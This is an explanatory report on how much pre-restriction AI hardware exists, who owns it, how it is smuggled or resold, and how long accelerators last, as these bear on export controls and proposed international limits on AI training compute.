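# Existing computer hardware and the difficulty of adding controls to it

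## What a restriction on computing does about machines already sold

In debates about controlling computing power, legacy hardware means the chips and computers made before a restriction took effect, which lack the controls it requires. A large supply of it exists whenever a new restriction begins. If a government orders chip makers to build a lock into each processor from next January, people who own earlier processors can go on using them without one. This leads to a simple argument that some computing would escape any restriction for years. The argument applies equally to a treaty that halts dangerous AI and to a ruler's attempt to keep rivals from competing. Whether it holds depends on how many of these machines exist, how long they last, whether anyone can change or recover them after sale, and how much a determined group could do with the rest.

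### Chips, servers and firmware

A chip is a small piece of silicon packed with transistors. *AI Chips*, a background paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes transistors as basic devices that switch between on (1) and off (0). The central processing unit (CPU) in a laptop works through varied instructions in quick succession. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images, applies one instruction to many numbers at once. The University of Illinois course text *AI hardware* compares this to a kitchen where all the cooks carry out each called-out step together, each on their own ingredients. A GPU can therefore get through a lot of work when the same steps suit all the data, but it works poorly when each item needs a separate decision. It is also built for high total output rather than a fast answer to any one request, so ordinary apps would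 feel slow on it.

A large AI model consists of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers called weights. To train it, a computer feeds data through the model, measures how far the output falls from the target, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. Almost all of this is multiplication and addition across long tables of numbers. An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for that arithmetic. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022. The graphics card in a gaming PC can do the same arithmetic, but more slowly and with less memory.

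Accelerators work inside servers, which are computers that sit in racks and receive jobs over a network. One common server design holds eight H100s. Cables connect servers into a cluster, and a data centre is the building that powers and cools them. All these machines contain firmware, the low-level software stored on a device to start it and run its basic functions. Firmware matters here because a manufacturer can often rewrite it after sale, whereas nobody can redesign the transistors of a finished chip.

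### How to count computing

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition. The computing that goes into a model is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs larger than 10^24 FLOP. The H100 is rated at 990 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, so one H100 at its full rated speed would need about 32 years to do a run of that size. A thousand H100s would need 12 days, or perhaps 23 in practice, since a real run might reach half the rated speed. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times as much computing as the threshold, by an estimate that the paper cites.

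That is the main reason training takes many chips. Developers have also chosen to use more of them over time. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an estimate that larger numbers of chips account for about 40% of the growth in training computing, longer runs for 33% and better chips for 27%. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run.

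Accelerators differ so much in speed that a count of chips is a poor measure of capacity. Analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's rated speed by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) treats about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips as one H100, so the 1.3 million Trainium2 chips it counts at two Amazon campuses come to nearly 870,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the largest single AI data center grew from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025.

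Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, while Scher and colleagues use 16-bit arithmetic or a score that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits. For an H100, the score is 990 × 16 = 15,840. The choice of measure seldom matters, because chips can usually do twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long.

A more serious weakness is that rated speed leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of current data, shows the world's capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips presumably outperform old ones by more than the difference in their rated speeds, at least for running agents. Measuring in H100-equivalents may therefore overstate what legacy hardware can do.

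### Stock and flow

The stock is the hardware that exists at a given moment, and the flow is the new hardware added each year. A restriction that applies only to the flow changes the stock only as fast as new machines replace old ones. Suppose a country has 30 million cars without seat belts when a law requires belts in every new car. If drivers buy 2 million new cars and scrap 2 million of the old ones each year, 20 million cars without belts are still on the road after five years, and the last of them are scrapped only after fifteen.

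The total computing power of the accelerators sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If sales had always grown at that rate and no chip ever wore out, the last two years of sales would make up 1 − 1/2.5², or 84%, of all existing capacity. With continued growth at that rate, a rule that applied only to new accelerators would soon cover most of the capacity in existence.

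Scher and colleagues argue that old accelerators still matter even as their share of all chips shrinks, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They have a point, since a hidden cluster of 50,000 chips can train the same model whether one million or one hundred million controlled chips exist elsewhere. If a restriction also cut chip production, the old chips' share would fall more slowly.

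### Who wants to restrict computing

Three kinds of actor have reason to restrict computing. States use export controls to keep advanced chips from rivals. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed course repeatedly. In January 2026 its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), moved some of these sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Advocates of an international halt want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until researchers know how to control it. They include Scher, Barnett and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, who fear that humans will otherwise go extinct. A ruler or ruling group may also want to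 keep the technology and deny it to challengers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario in which the US government races to build advanced AI and establish unilateral control over its development worldwide, and lists authoritarian power grabs among the ways this could go wrong.

An exporter, a treaty body and a dictator would all turn to chips for similar reasons. Barnett and Scher observe that advanced training needs many chips, and that chips are hard to hide in large numbers, easy to count, and made by only a few companies. The small number of manufacturers helps only with controlling new chips. Barnett judges that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips that have already been distributed, so all three would have more difficulty with the chips already sold.

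Their powers and aims differ, though. An exporting state has little direct authority over a chip once it is abroad, but it may only need to keep a rival some way behind. A ruler can send police to any building at home and exempt the government's own machines, but the challengers that matter may be in another country. A halt is more demanding than either, because a single large cluster outside it could defeat its purpose and the states that enforce it must also obey it. The tools overlap enough to be worrying, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that centralised chips, monitored training and tracked researchers could enable authoritarian abuse. They reply that uncontrolled development carries a larger risk of such abuse, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people.

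### The argument in five premises

The argument that existing hardware would defeat a restriction for years has the following premises, each listed with the conditions under which it would fail.

1. The stock is large and dispersed. This would be wrong, for the purpose of a given restriction, if a small number of known owners held nearly all the hardware capable of the forbidden activity. Billions of phones in private hands would not rescue the premise if phones were useless for that activity.

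2. The stock lasts for years. Chips might instead fail early, lose the software support they need, or cost so much to run beside newer models that owners scrap them. Only the first of these removes a machine from the reach of someone willing to pay for the electricity and write the software.

3. Nobody can alter the stock from a distance. A manufacturer would refute this by sending out an update that added an effective control to chips in the field, provided that owners could neither refuse the update nor undo it. The proviso is a hard one: Scher and colleagues note that owners could simply choose not to update their firmware.

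4. Nobody can get the stock back. Purchase records, searches, payments and penalties might between them recover almost everything. The difficult cases are the chips that someone has taken trouble to hide. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

5. What remains is enough to do what the restriction forbids. If the forbidden act is training a frontier model, the premise fails when the leftover chips lie in groups too small for the job and their owners cannot link them over the internet. If the forbidden act is running a dangerous model that already exists, a few chips may suffice.

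It follows that the restriction leaks for years. The second premise supplies the "for years", and the fifth makes the leak matter.

All five premises are matters of degree. If a government recovers 95% of a stock, the effort's success depends on what people can do with the other 5%. That changes over time, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year in the estimates Barnett collects. A leftover cluster that is too small to train a dangerous model when a restriction begins could become sufficient later without any added chips. If a single consumer GPU could train such a model, Barnett thinks control through computing would probably be infeasible. Barnett and Scher leave open the research question of how much gaming GPUs, data-centre CPUs and consumer CPUs would matter to a halt today. The premises could easily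 be true of household computers and false of data-centre accelerators, or the reverse, so each kind of machine needs to be assessed separately.

### Four things to do with an old machine

A regime can exempt an old machine, alter it, supervise it or take it.

Exemption, or grandfathering, applies a restriction only to new hardware. It costs little and angers few owners, but it relies on the problem shrinking as the old hardware ages. There is a recent example in American export policy. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS told bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise follow the rules that its new guidance did not require them to stop using, storing or servicing their chips "until further notice".

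Retrofitting a machine means adding a control after manufacture, through software, firmware or a physical change. One such control is remote attestation, in which a chip sends a distant party cryptographic proof of its identity and the software it runs. Scher and colleagues consider the technique immature and doubt that it would work on chips whose location nobody knows.

Supervision leaves the machine as it is and controls what people do with it, through inspectors, reports or licences. The United States moved in this direction in November 2026, when BIS (2026) issued an interim rule to stop companies in China from getting around the export ban by renting computing from data centres in other countries. CBS News's *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes this concern. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*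 (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The requirement therefore depends on who uses the chip rather than where it is. Premises three and four don't rule out supervision, because an inspector can still visit a machine that nobody can alter or remove. The main difficulty is that the machines are dispersed, and an inspector has to know which building to visit.

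Taking a machine can mean recalling, buying, confiscating or destroying it. This removes the most doubt, but it also costs the most money and ends the most lawful uses. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned existing AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country that later broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They nonetheless chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI systems. Their draft would leave groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents with their owners and move larger groups into monitored facilities.

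## How much unrestricted hardware exists and who holds it

A handful of companies own most of the world's AI accelerators and keep them in large data centres. Small cloud firms, universities, laboratories and resellers hold another few million H100-equivalents. Billions of people own phones, PCs or gaming cards. The premise that the stock is large and dispersed is right about household devices but mostly wrong about accelerators. It is hardest to judge for the accelerators held by smaller owners.

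### Accelerators sold so far

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. Many of those chips were not yet running, because installation takes weeks or months. If it takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, and if it takes six, about 12 million. The sales figure is the relevant one for a restriction, because owners can install the remaining chips later.

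The total goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That rate is higher than the 2.5 times a year since 2024 because the longer period includes the surge in orders during 2023. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected growth that year to be similar to 2025, when the stock tripled, so the total for December 2026 is probably far above 20 million. The detailed data on owners stop at the end of 2025.

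Nobody publishes a register of accelerators, so Epoch AI estimates how many Nvidia has sold from the revenue it reports each quarter for AI computing hardware. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated average price. If Nvidia earned $12 billion from H100s in a quarter and charged $30,000 for each, it sold 400,000 of them. The prices come from press reports and analysts, who often disagree, and some of the revenue is for complete servers rather than chips.

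This method can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% above his figure for Hopper and 15% below his figure for Blackwell.

Other manufacturers disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates what Google paid Broadcom and divides that by a price per chip, calculated from the cost of parts plus a profit margin. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. The figures for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least certain. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed volumes, which replaced estimates inferred from its data centres. Two months earlier, Epoch AI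 had raised its estimate of the capacity of all TPUs by 36%.

According to Epoch AI, most of the 90% intervals for a single type of chip in a single quarter span a factor of about two. The world total is more robust. The 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that disappeared in March amounted to about 740,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the total of 20 million.

The count leaves out some hardware, including Nvidia chips sold before 2022 and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and it does not subtract retired chips. These omissions probably make little difference while recent sales are so much larger than old ones. The count also leaves out unsold stock, whose status would depend on how a restriction was written. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025. If a restriction applied to chips sold after a certain date, Nvidia would have to add controls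 to its unsold chips or keep them. If it applied only to chips made after that date, the existing stock would all be legacy hardware.

### The main owners

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's accelerator capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Google's TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of these, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta had about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

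Two younger companies come next. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, has about 850,000 H100-equivalents, and that Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, has about 550,000. The CoreWeave estimate is unusually reliable because the company has disclosed both its number of GPUs and the electrical power of its data centres.

The companies that train the best-known models mostly rent their chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and each owned very little of that. OpenAI's capacity came mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Amazon and Google. A government could therefore restrict both developers largely by giving orders to these five companies.

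The hardware is also concentrated by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American government could regulate most of the world's accelerators under its own laws. A treaty would need only a few states to cover nearly all of them, although those states include rivals.

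Chinese companies can use more computing power than they have bought. They own just over 5% of the total by Epoch AI's count, which leaves out smuggled chips and rented capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

### Chips without a named owner

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) reports that Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. These numbers are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. The paper attributes 1.12 million "chips" to China, but Epoch AI's sales table lists 1.25 million from Huawei alone. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's chips come to about 710,000 and China's official purchases from Nvidia add about 400,000, for a total close to the paper's figure for China.

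The mistake is easy to make because the physical chips in the January version of that table happen to total about 20.7 million, with many slow chips offsetting a smaller number of fast ones.

The 15.7 million is the sum of the five hyperscalers' 14.3 million (71% of the 20.2 million total) and the holdings of CoreWeave and xAI. Apart from a few small owners, these seven American companies, with 78% of the capacity, are the only ones Epoch AI can name. Epoch AI traced the capacity by estimating how much each company bought, not by locating individual chips, and the data centres it had catalogued housed only 15% of the total. Governments could close much of that gap by asking the seven companies to list where their chips are.

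That leaves 4.5 million H100-equivalents, 3.36 million of which went to buyers that are neither Chinese nor large American companies. Small cloud companies probably own most of these, and Epoch AI says there are at least dozens of such companies. Others belong to projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that want their own machines, and research bodies such as the American national laboratories. Tesla reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten mention a small university cluster with half a megawatt of power capacity, enough for roughly 500 H100s.

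The size of this remainder is uncertain because Epoch AI calculates it by subtraction, so any error in the figure for a large owner also changes the remainder. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips, which had inflated the remainder by about a million H100-equivalents.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That seems reasonable, because Epoch AI relies on public information, while investigators could use invoices from Nvidia and the server makers. Even a million would supply a thousand clusters of a thousand H100s, each of which could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days. This doesn't show that anyone could assemble such clusters in secret, but premise one still holds in a weaker form. Perhaps 5% of accelerator capacity is dispersed among unknown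 owners, which is enough to matter.

The number of data centres also rises steeply as the minimum size counted falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, roughly enough to power 10,000 H100s. The same study estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s, though most of these presumably contain ordinary servers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would set its limit lower still, at 16 H100-equivalents, which two common AI servers would reach.

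### Smuggled and resold chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China despite export controls by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed many of them on to China. To allow for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave a total of 530,000. That rate is close to guesswork, since Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. A second method, multiplying the number of dealers in China's grey market by their likely sales, gave 700,000. Trade records offer some independent support. Epoch AI's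 *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Much of the grey market is small-scale. Reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and one dealer described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise. After a chip has passed through a front company and a broker, its paperwork no longer shows where it is, which would make any new restriction difficult to apply from the start. Lawful second-hand sales also make records less reliable. Epoch AI's counts start from manufacturers' revenue and do not track a chip when its first buyer resells it.

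### Phones, PCs and gaming cards

Household devices are far more numerous. Microsoft said in 2025 that Windows ran on more than 1.4 billion devices a month. Apple reported more than 2.35 billion active devices in January 2025, and Google counted 3 billion active Android devices in 2021. These figures add up to nearly 7 billion devices, even with an old figure for Android. The companies count devices that have recently connected to their services, so the totals leave out unused ones, such as old laptops in storage.

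Gaming cards are the household hardware most similar to accelerators. The market analysts Jon Peddie Research counted about 35 million graphics cards shipped for desktop computers in 2024. Shipment figures don't measure how many cards are still in use. Nvidia's RTX 4060, a popular mid-range model, can do about 30 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If 100 million cards of that speed were in use, together they would equal 3 million H100s on paper, or about 15% of the accelerators sold by the end of 2025.

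Adding up rated speeds can make household devices look as important as data centres. Apple rates the AI processor in its 2024 iPhones at 35 trillion operations per second, presumably with 8-bit numbers. An H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion of those per second, as many as about 57 phones. A billion such phones would equal about 18 million H100s, almost as much computing power as every accelerator sold by the end of 2025, though most phones are slower.

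That conclusion would be wrong for training large models, because the phones cannot usefully work together on one job. Each has perhaps 8 gigabytes of memory, which its apps and operating system also need, and it would soon overheat or drain its battery. Its AI processor is designed to run small models that have already been trained. Billions of devices can multiply numbers, but an estimate of the computing useful for AI should count only hardware that can hold a large model and exchange results quickly. Nearly all of that hardware is in data centres.

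Ordinary servers sit in data centres with fast networks, and recent server CPUs include circuits for AI arithmetic. These CPUs are still much slower than GPUs at this work, and it is unclear how much they would add to a large training run.

### How many gaming cards match 16 H100s

Reaching the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft by Scher and colleagues would take about 76 of the best household graphics cards. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card released in 2025, can do about 209.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second when it keeps its running totals in the more precise 32-bit format. An H100 does 990 trillion, so the number of cards is 16 × 990 / 209.5.

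| | 16 H100s | 76 RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 15,840 | 15,922 |
| Memory in each chip or card | 80 GB | 32 GB |
| Total memory | 1,280 GB | 2,432 GB |
| Fastest link from each chip or card | 900 GB/s | 128 GB/s |
| Maximum power of the chips or cards | 11 kW | 44 kW |
| Approximate price, without servers | $400,000 | $152,000 |

Epoch AI's 8-bit measure would give only 38 cards, because Nvidia's gaming cards reach their highest rating when they keep running totals in a less precise format. The choice of measure therefore changes this answer by a factor of two, though it seldom matters for accelerators.

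The gaming cards compare well on total memory and on price, if a buyer can get them at the launch price of about $2,000, but each card has little memory. Training a model with 70 billion weights takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight in a common arrangement, or 1,120 gigabytes. That fits in 14 H100s but needs at least 35 RTX 5090s, and splitting the model across more cards means they have to send each other more data.

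RTX 5090s also exchange data more slowly than H100s. Within a server, eight H100s communicate over dedicated links at up to 900 gigabytes per second each. The RTX 5090 has no such link, so it must use the PC's ordinary expansion slot, which is about a seventh as fast. The cards would spend much of their time waiting for data, so a builder would need more than 76 of them to match the H100s. The exact number depends on the AI model and the engineers' skill.

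A person with enough money could still put 76 gaming cards in one room and train something with them. The cards would draw about 44 kilowatts, which is more than a normal house can supply but manageable for a small business. A treaty that applied its threshold to gaming cards by rated speed would cover a large gaming café or an animation studio and exempt almost every household. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs from their analysis and leave them for later research.

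Cards in separate homes are a much weaker substitute because the connections between them are slow. Suppose volunteers train a model with 10 billion weights and must send each other a full set of changes, which is 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. An H100 could send that to its neighbour in about a twentieth of a second. A home connection with an upload speed of 100 megabits per second would take 27 minutes, and a training run may require many thousands of such exchanges. Engineers can reduce the delay by compressing the changes and sending them less often. Koopmanschap and Barten list training over slow connections among the trends that could eventually bring consumer GPUs within reach of a violation.

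Running a finished model is much easier than training one. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 50 billion weights takes up 25 gigabytes and fits on a single RTX 5090. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes and would need at least 16 of the cards, which a small company or a few enthusiasts could afford. If a restriction is meant to stop people from running a dangerous model they already have, then gaming cards should be counted and premise one is much stronger.

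## How long chips and computers stay usable

AI accelerators usually keep working for at least six years, and some have run for eight. Press reports often give shorter lives of one to three years, but these figures come from a single anonymous estimate or refer to how long a chip earns a good return. Premise two, that the stock lasts for years, is well supported, although the H100 and its successors are too new for anyone to know how long they will last. A restriction that cut off the supply of new chips would probably lengthen the lives of old ones, because owners would have more reason to repair them.

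### Four kinds of service life

A device's physical life ends when it fails beyond repair. Its economic life ends when running it costs more than it earns. Its accounting life is the period over which its owner spreads the purchase price in the company's books, a practice called depreciation. Its support life ends when the manufacturer stops issuing updates for it.

Nvidia's A100, which began shipping in June 2020, has an accounting life that differs widely from its economic life. *GPU Useful Life*, an unsigned compilation of company filings and press reports, gives depreciation periods of four years for the cloud company Nebius and six for CoreWeave. On those schedules, an A100 bought in 2020 would have had no book value by 2024 or 2026. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has contracts to rent out A100s into 2029,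 which would give the chip an economic life of nine years.

Nvidia still supports the A100. It dropped the older V100 from new versions of CUDA, its software for programming GPUs, after eight years, according to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026). On the same schedule, support for the A100 would end in about 2028. The A100's physical lifespan is harder to estimate because so few have worn out.

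A determined evader can keep using a chip until it physically fails. The chip's economic and accounting lives still matter because they influence when large companies sell their hardware. A working chip sold by Amazon or Microsoft may go to a buyer whom a government would find much harder to trace.

### Titan and Summit

The most detailed record of GPU failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), a study from the laboratory, covers more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation.

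In Titan's early years, about one GPU failed each week, whereas engineers had projected one a day. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, reports that failures began to rise in July 2015 and peaked at an average of 12 GPUs a day. The cause was a manufacturing fault on the card that carried the GPU, not in the GPU chip itself, and heat and age made it worse. By July 2017 the laboratory had replaced 9,500 GPUs, about half the total.

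Fewer than half of Titan's GPUs failed within five years. The laboratory also removed many working cards because a model from Nvidia predicted that they would fail soon. In *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023), Min, Hong and colleagues counted 4,220 failures, or 22%, among 19,319 GPUs that the laboratory had installed before 2016. The other 15,099 had not failed when last observed. The 22% figure is probably too low, since some of the cards removed early would have failed if they had stayed. Without the replacements, between 22% and half of the GPUs would have failed.

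Cooling made a large difference to how long Titan's GPUs lasted. Each cabinet held three cages of GPUs, with cold air entering at the bottom. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke uses the laboratory's survival curves for the bottom cage, where more than 95% of GPUs lasted three years. At six years, more than 90% still worked in the two lowest positions, but only a little over 60% did in the highest ones. The 90% six-year survival rate that people quote for Titan is therefore the rate for its best-cooled GPUs.

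Oak Ridge's next machine, Summit, did better with the 27,756 Nvidia V100s it used from 2018 to 2024. Zeoli reports that they were busy more than 80% of the time for five and a half years, and that only 0.4% had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct. Such errors accounted for 73% of the failures that Min and colleagues counted on Titan. The V100s could also have failed in other ways, so 0.4% isn't their total failure rate, but Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory had to buy a second set of GPUs.

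### The 9% failure rate

Modern accelerators use far more power than Titan's GPUs, and critics argue that they burn out sooner. SpaceDaily carried a report in December 2025 that cited a 9% annual failure rate from a Meta study. Meta's paper doesn't contain that rate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the faults that interrupted a training run on 16,384 H100s over 54 days. There were 419 unexpected interruptions, and Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, scaled these up to a full year:

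220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 = 9.1%

This is a rate of interruptions, not of dead chips. A single memory fault can stop a job on thousands of GPUs, but software can usually block off the damaged memory and restart the GPU. Meta's engineers had to do significant manual work only three times in the 54 days. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from training failures, cites two studies of how often a restart on the same hardware is enough. At ByteDance, restarting fixed 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs, while in a study of 256 GPUs it fixed 73%. Both figures include failures unrelated to GPUs, and the gap between them shows how much the success of a restart depends on the cluster.

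Replacement records are more useful. Operators of Delta, a research cluster in Illinois, replaced six GPUs in the periods that Zeoli cites. His rates imply that they replaced four of 448 A100s over 895 days (0.36% a year) and two of 608 H100s over 146 days (0.82% a year). With only two replacements, the true rate for the H100s could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of the same cluster, describes engineers clearing GPU errors by resetting the whole server. The cluster lost only 320 GPU-hours of useful computation to errors in total.

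Meta's own interruption rate has also fallen. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, the paper's figures imply that faults in GPU processors and memory interrupted the job at a rate of about 3% per GPU per year. Some of the improvement came from removing GPUs that misbehaved, which makes the remaining GPUs look more reliable.

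*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, reports a worse record at IBM, whose AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month. At 2% a month, about a fifth of the machines would break down each year. These rates probably include faults in any part of a server, and repaired machines can return to service. But many of the failed machines had to be repaired by the vendor, so an owner whom the vendor refused to serve would lose machines faster than IBM did.

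### The claim of one to three years

Shilov's article is also the main source for the claim that data-centre GPUs last one to three years. It quotes an unnamed AI architect at Google's parent company, who gave an opinion but no failure data. An investor had posted the architect's words on social media, and Goedecke traced the post to what appears to be a paid interview with a research firm that sells insiders' answers to investors. He thinks this arrangement rewards people for sounding confident.

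Even at the 9% rate, 75% of chips would still work after three years, which contradicts that claim. Google's own practice also contradicts it. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports a statement by the research firm Alpine Macro that Google was running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. These would be the second and third generations, which date from 2017 and 2018 according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). The statement shows that some TPUs last that long, but it doesn't give the share that do.

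In February 2026 Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, made a similar remark about A100s. Some accounts have him saying that Amazon had never retired an A100 server, but Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman said space data centers likely to take longer* adds an exception for servers that had broken down or reached the end of their life. The remark is therefore weak evidence about how often A100s break, but better evidence that Amazon had found working ones worth keeping.

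Together, these cases make it very unlikely that chips typically stay in working order for less than three years. When Epoch AI counts chips, it assumes they typically last three to six years. That seems reasonable for how long the first owner uses a chip, but it is probably too short for how long the chip can work.

### Survival curves and half-lives

A survival function, S(t), gives the share of devices that still work at age t. The half-life is the age at which that share falls to one half. If a constant fraction r of the surviving chips fails each year, then

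S(t) = (1 − r)^t and half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − r)

If 9% of the remaining chips fail each year (r = 0.09), half will have failed after about 7.3 years. This estimate counts every interruption in Meta's training run as a permanent chip failure, so it overstates failures in the early years.

If 90% of chips survive for six years, as they did in Titan's coolest positions, the same formula gives an annual loss of 1.7% and a half-life of nearly 40 years. For Delta's A100s, it gives a half-life of more than 190 years. These half-lives are not believable, because the formula assumes a constant failure rate, while capacitors and other parts degrade with age. A low failure rate among young chips can't be used to predict when they will start to wear out.

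Engineers often represent wear-out with a Weibull distribution, S(t) = exp(−(t/η)^k). Here η sets the timescale and k determines how the failure rate changes with age. The rate is constant if k = 1 and rises with age if k is greater than 1. The last column of the table uses k = 3, an illustrative value rather than a measured one.

| Age of chip | 9% lost each year | 90% survive six years, constant rate | 90% survive six years, wear-out with k = 3 |
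|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 75% | 95% | 99% |
| 6 years | 57% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 years | 39% | 84% | 61% |
| 15 years | 24% | 77% | 19% |
| 20 years | 15% | 70% | 2% |
| Half-life | 7.3 years | 39 years | 11 years |

The two right-hand columns are almost the same for the first six years, which is about the length of the Titan and Summit records. Those records are therefore evidence that most chips survive for six years, but they are too short to show how many survive for fifteen. The wear-out curve starts much higher than the 9% curve but eventually falls below it. A half-life of roughly 7 to 11 years seems a sensible working range for accelerators in ordinary data centres.

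Real failures don't always follow a smooth curve. The double-bit errors on Titan came in two waves, the first at around three and a half years, so Min and colleagues had to combine two distributions to describe them. A similar fault in a modern product could disable a large part of the stock within a year or two, but no government could rely on this happening.

### Why companies retire working chips

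Large companies usually retire accelerators for financial reasons. The depreciation period is a forecast of when the company will retire them, and investors argue about it because it affects reported profits. A company that buys a chip for $30,000 records a cost of $10,000 a year if it depreciates the chip over three years, or $5,000 a year over six years.

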